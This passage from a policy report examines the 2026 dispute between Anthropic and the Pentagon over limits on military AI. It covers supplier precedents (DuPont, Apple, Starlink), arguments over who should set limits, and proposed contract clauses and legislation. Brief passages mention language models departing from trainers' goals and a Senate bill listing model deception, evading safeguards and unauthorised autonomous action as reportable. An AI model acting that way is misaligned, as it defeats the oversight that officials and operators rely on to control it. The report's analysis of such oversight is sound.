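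The promise to cover losses became common in dangerous work. Under a 1958 law, the Pentagon can agree case by case to pay for damage from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". The Department of Defense's *DoD Commercial Space Integration Strategy* (2024) says that the Air Force has used this power mostly for space launches and nuclear activities.

DuPont is therefore a good precedent for a supplier that sets conditions on its own part in a military project, but a poor one for Anthropic's red lines, because DuPont did not ask for a say in whether or where the government used the bomb. Few suppliers have had as much leverage, and DuPont used it to protect its reputation and finances.

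### Apple and the locked phone

Apple's dispute with the FBI is relevant here because the government wanted a company to change its product, although the dispute was about a criminal investigation, not a purchase.

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with the police. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not the passcode, and feared that ten wrong guesses would erase the data. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

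Apple had already handed over data from its own servers, but it refused to write the software. It argued that other investigators would demand the same tool and that criminals might eventually get hold of it. The government had the court order and a sympathetic case, but Apple had technical leverage because an iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's digital signature.

On 28 March the Justice Department dropped the request because it had got into the phone with outside help, so Apple's refusal set no legal precedent. The department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not fully explored its own options before going to court. Police forces now buy unlocking tools from specialist companies, which look for flaws in the phones while Apple tries to fix them.

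Apple refused to make a new tool for the FBI, but it did not claim a right to decide which phones the FBI could search. Its refusal most resembles a developer declining to retrain a model. A developer that forbids some uses of a model it has already delivered is asking for more than Apple did.

### What happened with Starlink

The closest parallel to the dispute over Claude is the case of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, but many accounts of that case are wrong. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for help, and Musk switched the service on within hours. SpaceX donated the first terminals, and Poland, the United States and others later supplied more.

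The best-known error concerns Starlink coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. According to Musk, the area never had coverage, and he refused an emergency request to extend it to the port of Sevastopol. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had turned off existing coverage, then conceded that this was wrong. CNN and the *Washington Post* also corrected their reports (Snopes, 2023).

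However, SpaceX did reportedly cut off Ukrainian troops. Reuters (2025) reported that around 30 September 2022 Musk ordered a shutdown in areas that included Kherson, where Ukraine was advancing. Three people familiar with the order said engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official said an encirclement of Russian troops failed as a result, although Ukraine later took the area. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error.

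Musk had no Pentagon contract for Ukraine when he refused the request over Crimea, so he was not breaking one. SpaceX did have standard terms, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that they limit offensive use. According to SpaceNews, she accepted the use of Starlink for military communications but not for controlling attack drones, and said the company had taken steps to restrict that use. She also admitted that nobody had thought much about the matter at the start. Defense One (2023) was sceptical of her remark that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized", because SpaceX had agreed in 2020 to study battlefield uses with the US Army.

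SpaceX had enormous leverage because Ukraine had no comparable service. Ukraine's supporters could offer money, which SpaceX wanted. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was paying for Starlink in Ukraine, and The Japan Times (2024) put the value of the contract at $23 million for a year. The common claim that the Pentagon bought the service on its own terms is plausible but unproven, because the department told Defense News (2023) that it would not disclose the details.

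The Pentagon's aims are clearer. Kendall said the military could not rely on commercial systems without assurances that they would be available in wartime. The Department of Defense later made it policy to use contracts to secure access to commercial space services "across the spectrum of conflict", ahead of the supplier's other customers if necessary. It also moved to Starshield, SpaceX's military service. By December 2024 some 3,000 terminals in Ukraine had access to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024).

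The argument over using Starlink for weapons returned in 2026, this time with the Pentagon as the user. On 1 March, two days after Hegseth denounced Anthropic for seeking a veto, Musk responded to a picture of an American attack drone that appeared to carry a Starlink terminal. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* quotes him as saying that using commercial Starlink for weapons breaks its terms of service and "is shut down when discovered", and that Starshield is a separate network "not under SpaceX control".

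The Pentagon denied breaking its agreement. Jeans reported for Reuters in May that SpaceX then asked for about $25,000 per drone connection instead of $5,000. The drones had cost about $30,000 each. The Pentagon was using them to bomb Iran, and it paid. Musk disputed the report but repeated that the military had made "improper use" of the civilian system, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims US Military Used Starlink In Suicide Drones*.

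The claim that no supplier tells a military how to use what it buys is false. SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's most important suppliers, publicly forbade the use of one of its products in weapons in the middle of a war, and no public report suggests that officials considered designating the company a supply chain risk. But SpaceX also sold a military version, so its rule mostly determined which service the Pentagon had to buy and at what price. Anthropic would not sell Claude without its two limits at any price. Suppliers do rarely keep a permanent limit on missions while continuing to sell, partly because the maker of a rifle or a truck has never had a practical way to enforce one.

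### Product, service or adviser?

Once Anthropic has handed over Claude Gov, the model is much like a product such as a rifle. The maker of a product may still warn the buyer about what it cannot safely do. A helicopter's manual gives a maximum weight, and a commander who exceeds it in an emergency takes responsibility for the result. On this view, Anthropic should have told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, declined to guarantee it for that purpose and left the decision to officers. Anthropic could answer that a mistake might harm civilians, who never agreed to the risk. A warning about reliability also would not address mass surveillance, where the worry is partly that the model would work.

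A model in the developer's own cloud is more like a continuing **service**. OpenAI's computers would process each military request, much as Starlink's satellites carry video from a drone. Because the supplier is taking part in the operation, Musk's point about complicity has some force, and the supplier has a better claim to decide in advance what it will take part in. But the military also depends on the supplier from hour to hour. The Kherson shutdown shows why a military would insist that a supplier settle its limits before the fighting starts and give long notice before it withdraws. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier met the demand for notice.

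In use, a model can also resemble an expert **adviser**. An officer who asks which vehicles in a photograph are missile launchers wants a judgment. Militaries are used to human experts who decline a task or say that a plan is unlawful, and an officer can question them and ask for a second opinion. A refusal trained into a model is harder to accept, because the developer decided on it months earlier, it affects every user at once, and the model may explain it poorly. The comparison supports refusals that the developer discloses beforehand, so that officers can plan around them, but not giving the developer a part in the officer's decision, since advisers do not command and federal rules forbid contractors to command troops.

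The best comparison can change during a single contract. Just after delivery, Claude Gov is most like a rifle, a finished product. When the Pentagon wants the next version, it is asking Anthropic's engineers to do new work, and DuPont showed in 1942 that a company can set terms for such work even during a world war.

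## Who should decide, and through what instrument?

Suppliers have sometimes set terms for military work, but that does not show that they should. Hegseth and Michael say that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the military uses AI, within the law. Amodei says that a developer may set limits where it knows its model is unreliable or where the law has fallen behind. Several legal scholars want Congress to set the limits.

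### Should officials and commanders decide?

Hegseth's argument begins with accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Almost nobody in the dispute rejects this. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Tillipman reports that Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

But much of this work is classified, and voters can't judge a use they never hear about. Hegseth could reply that some members of Congress, inspectors general and judges can see classified work, while a developer's executives usually see less of it. That is a good reply, but it depends on those overseers reviewing the work.

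The argument's next step is that a limit on lawful uses takes a decision away from accountable officials. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares such a limit to Lockheed Martin selling the Pentagon an F-35 and then telling it which missions to fly. But a company that declines to take part in a mission doesn't stop it, because the Pentagon can use another tool. An official who signs a contract with two such limits has also made that decision himself, and if his successor disagrees, the government can end the contract.

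This objection is weaker when no other tool is good enough, because one company's terms then work much like public policy. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep the tool until it had a replacement.

Rozenshtein asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine that a later president's agencies rely on xAI, and that xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Most of those readers would presumably want that president to be free to drop xAI. The example gives a government good reason to avoid depending on a single supplier and to replace any supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it doesn't justify punishing that supplier.

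Hegseth's remaining premise is that the law already sets the limits. Rozenshtein answers that surveillance law has not kept up with AI, so "lawful" covers more than it used to. If legislators never considered a use, its legality is weak evidence of what voters' representatives want. Michael could respond that officials have always been free to adopt new tools until Congress forbids them, and that Congress has known for years that agencies buy personal data. That fairly describes how American government usually works, but it also means that his argument is democratic only to the extent that Congress pays attention.

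Hegseth has a strong case against a developer that wants a say during an operation, but a much weaker one against limits that officials accept before it starts.

### When may a developer set limits?

Amodei's argument about weapons is that Anthropic knows how its models fail, and that a supplier should not provide a product for a use it knows to be unsafe. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough". The US District Court for the Northern District of California lists among its undisputed facts that language models can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little human supervision.

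The Pentagon can object that Anthropic understands Claude but not the battlefield. A model that picks the wrong vehicle once in 50 attempts may still be more accurate than officers looking at the same images, and only the military can use classified data to make that comparison. Amodei's best reply is that somebody has to do the testing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's independent testing office faces a two-thirds cut in this year's budget request.

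If Anthropic objects to lethal autonomous warfare only because Claude makes too many mistakes, it also has to drop the objection once Claude makes few enough. Deciding when that has happened requires a test, a pass mark and preferably a judge other than Anthropic. Otherwise a temporary limit could last forever, and Michael could reasonably suspect that the engineering objection was really a moral one. The Pentagon may already be building part of such a test. Last year's defence law requires it to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

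Amodei's case against mass surveillance is harder to classify because he gives several reasons. Besides his points about Claude's reliability and outdated law, he warned in his January essay of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That warning is a moral claim, and a more accurate model would increase the danger.

| Claim | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unreliable | Claude mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher | Good results in a realistic test |
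| The law has fallen behind | An agency profiles a crowd from purchased data that no statute covers | A law that deals with the practice |
| The use is wrong | A government ranks its citizens by their politics | Nothing about the model or the law |

If Congress passed a law that let the military profile crowds from purchased data with a judge's approval, Anthropic could no longer complain that the law was outdated, whether or not it liked the result. If the company still refused, it would have to argue that the practice is wrong even with a judge's approval.

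Critics ask why a few executives' moral views should count for so much. Rozenshtein says that reasonable people disagree about how much automated surveillance is appropriate and whether autonomous weapons might reduce both civilian and military casualties, and he thinks Congress should settle such disagreements. But a company needs much less authority to decline to take part than to make the rule. A doctor who refuses to help with an execution does not claim the power to abolish the death penalty, but does have to accept that the prison may hire someone else, as Amodei accepted that the Pentagon might.

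The government's ability to hire someone else is also the main practical weakness of this position. Rozenshtein argues that Anthropic's stance cannot constrain the government, because another company will sell it unconstrained AI. According to Tillipman, Altman likewise told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect say, "We'll do whatever you want." A developer can still have good reasons to refuse, just as the doctor can, but its refusal protects the public only while other developers also refuse or its model is clearly better.

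Altman leaves operational decisions to officials, but he wants to keep OpenAI's safety stack and hopes the government will accept it "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman asks which prevails if the stack blocks something the all-lawful-uses clause permits. If the stack prevails, OpenAI is setting its own limit through software instead of a contract. If the clause prevails, OpenAI would have to remove the block, and its "full discretion" over the stack would mean little in the cases that matter most.

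### Should Congress decide?

Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract". Her argument is that rules on surveillance and lethal force should be public, should apply whichever company supplies the model, and should outlast the officials who negotiated them. Contracts do badly on all of these:

- **They are secret.** OpenAI did not even disclose what type of contract it had signed, so outsiders could not tell which procedures would apply in a dispute.
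- **They are uneven.** Each contract binds only its own parties. Michael admitted that the Pentagon signed all four of the 2025 agreements "without a lot of specificity", as Defense One reported.
- **They are easy to change.** Altman announced OpenAI's new surveillance terms by posting an internal memo on X. Those changes made the contract stricter, but the parties could loosen it just as quickly and need not tell anyone.

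The Pentagon can fairly object that it cannot publish how it uses AI against an enemy, but publishing a rule reveals much less than publishing how it is applied. Anyone can read the surveillance statutes, although most of what agencies do under them is secret.

A harder objection is that government lawyers would usually be the first to interpret a statute too, as they are with OpenAI's contract. But Congress can write definitions, require officials to keep records, demand reports and withhold funding. A contractor, by contrast, usually has to keep working if the government breaks the terms, and claim compensation later.

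Congress is also slow. In late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that outside groups were pinning their hopes on the annual defence bill. So supporters of this position still need to say who decides in the meantime. Rozenshtein answers that a company may keep its limits and the government may go elsewhere, so that "Neither side gets to conscript the other." That seems a sensible default, because either side can walk away and Congress can still act later. But it gives the public no protection once another company agrees to do the work.

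*Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that Congress should restrict a military use of AI if the public finds it unacceptable, and separately should strengthen the legal protections around procurement if people are uncomfortable with the government forcing companies to yield. Most 2026 proposals attempt only one of these.

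### What officials and legislators proposed

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Position it mostly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI clause, March draft | Replaced by the June draft | Almost no effect | Overrides a developer's ban | Officials decide |
| Civilian AI clause, June draft | Comment period closed in August | Almost no effect | Leaves room for a developer's ban | Developers may set limits |
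| Senate defence bill | Negotiators finishing a joint text with the House | Conditions, but no ban | Apparently a broad ban for the military | Congress decides |
| House defence bill | Same negotiation | Pentagon rewrites its own policy | No known ban | Officials decide |
| Separate Senate bills | Some wording moved into the defence bill | Varies | Some stricter than the defence bill | Congress decides |
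| Pentagon working group | Announced in March, no known meeting | None | None | Officials decide, with advice |

### The civilian procurement clause

On 6 March, two days after Anthropic received its designation letter, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard clause for the AI it buys on behalf of other agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) directed contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. The clause would have extended Hegseth's demand well beyond the military.

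The clause included an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", which the law firm Baker Botts highlighted. It would also have taken precedence over a seller's commercial terms, including terms the government had previously accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Tillipman notes that it would have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It would therefore have covered some model refusals as well as usage policies.

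Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even if it had bought access to the model by clicking "accept" on terms it could not negotiate. It would in effect be promising the government something that Anthropic had just refused to promise.

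Industry objected, and GSA's revision in June was much narrower. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government could now use a model only for the purposes and work described in the contract. The clause would apply only when a language model processes government data, but not when the model is part of a common product such as a word processor. The contractor would not have to disclose its source code or model weights.

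The difference matters for surveillance. Suppose an immigration agency buys a model to summarise case files, then wants to use it to profile people at a protest. Under the March draft, the agency could have done so if its lawyers thought the profiling lawful, regardless of the developer's usage policy. Under the June draft, it would need a contract that covered the new work, and the developer could decline. Neither draft matters much for autonomous weapons, because civilian agencies do not use them.

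The June draft still gives officials some influence over how developers train their models. It requires models to follow "unbiased AI principles", such as being truthful and not favouring "ideological dogmas". An agency that finds a breach must explain it in writing and let the contractor fix it before terminating the contract for cause. An official could call a refusal to profile protesters ideological, but the right to a written explanation gives the developer more protection than Anthropic had in March.

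GSA scheduled a public hearing in July and asked for written comments by 3 August. It may since have issued a final clause, and it was free to change the June wording. Even so, companies and the public could read the proposed terms and object to them before they took effect, which they could not do with any of the Pentagon's contracts.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The House Armed Services Committee approved the fiscal 2027 bill by 44 votes to 12 in early June, and the Senate Armed Services Committee followed by 18 to 9 a week later (Grantham and Peters, 2026, *The National Defense Authorization Act Gets Defense Spending on the Right Path*).

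The Senate committee's text is the most detailed attempt so far to limit military AI by law. It largely follows a bill that the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes wording from Senator Mark Kelly, who aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

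The text keeps the "appropriate levels of human judgment" of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 but gives the phrase more content. According to Liang, a system would have to:

- let human operators supervise it and intervene or shut it down;
- have a fail-safe for taking manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

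The bill would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Suppose the Pentagon wanted to connect a cloud model to its missiles, with no officer approving individual strikes. Anthropic's red line would forbid this. The Senate text would probably allow it if an operator could supervise and stop the system, the records were adequate, and the system passed its review and its tests against an adaptive enemy. The bill treats autonomous weapons mainly as a problem of reliability and control, as Amodei does. Its repository could supply the evidence for deciding when his objection no longer applies, but the bill relies on the testing office that faces the budget cut.

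The text sounds stricter on surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. On its face, that forbids a Pentagon analyst from using AI to profile even one protester, whether or not the data came from a broker. It would protect foreigners in the country, whom OpenAI's wording on "U.S. persons and nationals" may leave out, but it would not protect Americans abroad. A ban this broad presumably has exceptions, since the military has to investigate crimes on its own bases. Liang finds the protections less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals. A defence bill also would not normally restrict the FBI or immigration agencies.

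If the Senate text became law, it would narrow what every all-lawful-uses contract permits, including xAI's, without any developer having to refuse. Hegseth could not then remove the limits by rewriting a directive, as the June presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to do with Directive 3000.09.

However, the senators on the Armed Services Committee were not taking Anthropic's side, because they wanted to constrain the Pentagon themselves while reducing its suppliers' power to do so. In its text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and gives developers no right to set their own limits. The committee also says its bill would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data of the kind that hampered F-35 repairs.

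The House committee's version mostly leaves the matter to the Pentagon. It tells the department to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI and to consider many of the same issues, but it sets fewer requirements. A compromise could easily keep the Senate's topics but drop its requirements. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits.

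By 4 December, negotiators had nearly finished the joint text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders expected to release it within days, with new controls on chip exports to China attached. She did not say whether the Senate's limits on military AI had survived.

If they did not, the next Congress could try again. Democrats won majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats are planning oversight of agencies' AI surveillance tools and of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) adds that they have promised to examine the Pentagon's contracting decisions, which could make some of the secret terms public. Passing a law will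 be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them.

### The other Senate bills

Several Democratic senators introduced bills in the weeks before the committee vote. Kirsten Gillibrand's would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons as well as from launching them, a limit the committee did not adopt. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin offered separate proposals. Much of the proposal Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam went into the committee's text. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

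S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill, takes a different approach. It lists types of "materially concerning model behavior", apparently as things to report to the Pentagon. These include deception, evading safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and a greatly increased ability to carry out cyberattacks.

A reporting duty of this kind is consistent with Amodei's premise that developers know things about their models that the military needs to know, but not with his conclusion, because the Pentagon would receive the warning and then decide for itself. Officials could read the report and carry on, but there would be a record, and an official who ignored a written warning before a fatal mistake would have to explain why. For risks of malfunction, a reporting duty may be better than a refusal, since it would still work if the Pentagon switched suppliers. It would not address the risks of a surveillance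 system that works as officials intend.

### The Pentagon's working group

The remaining proposal, and the least formal, is a working group of developers, cloud companies and officials that the Pentagon planned to convene, according to OpenAI. There seems to be no public record of a meeting, and OpenAI did not say whether Anthropic would have a seat.

A group like this fits Altman's view that developers should offer technical expertise and leave the decisions to officials. On weapons, it could usefully agree on how to test whether a model can pick targets reliably and what score would be good enough. The developers would bring knowledge of where their models tend to fail, and the officers of what an enemy would do to fool the models.

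The group is poorly suited to settling the argument about surveillance. OpenAI's description doesn't give it power to bind the Pentagon, and doesn't include legislators or anyone speaking for the people whose data an agency might search. If officials and executives agreed in private that profiling a crowd was acceptable, they would be repeating what Tillipman dislikes about the contracts.
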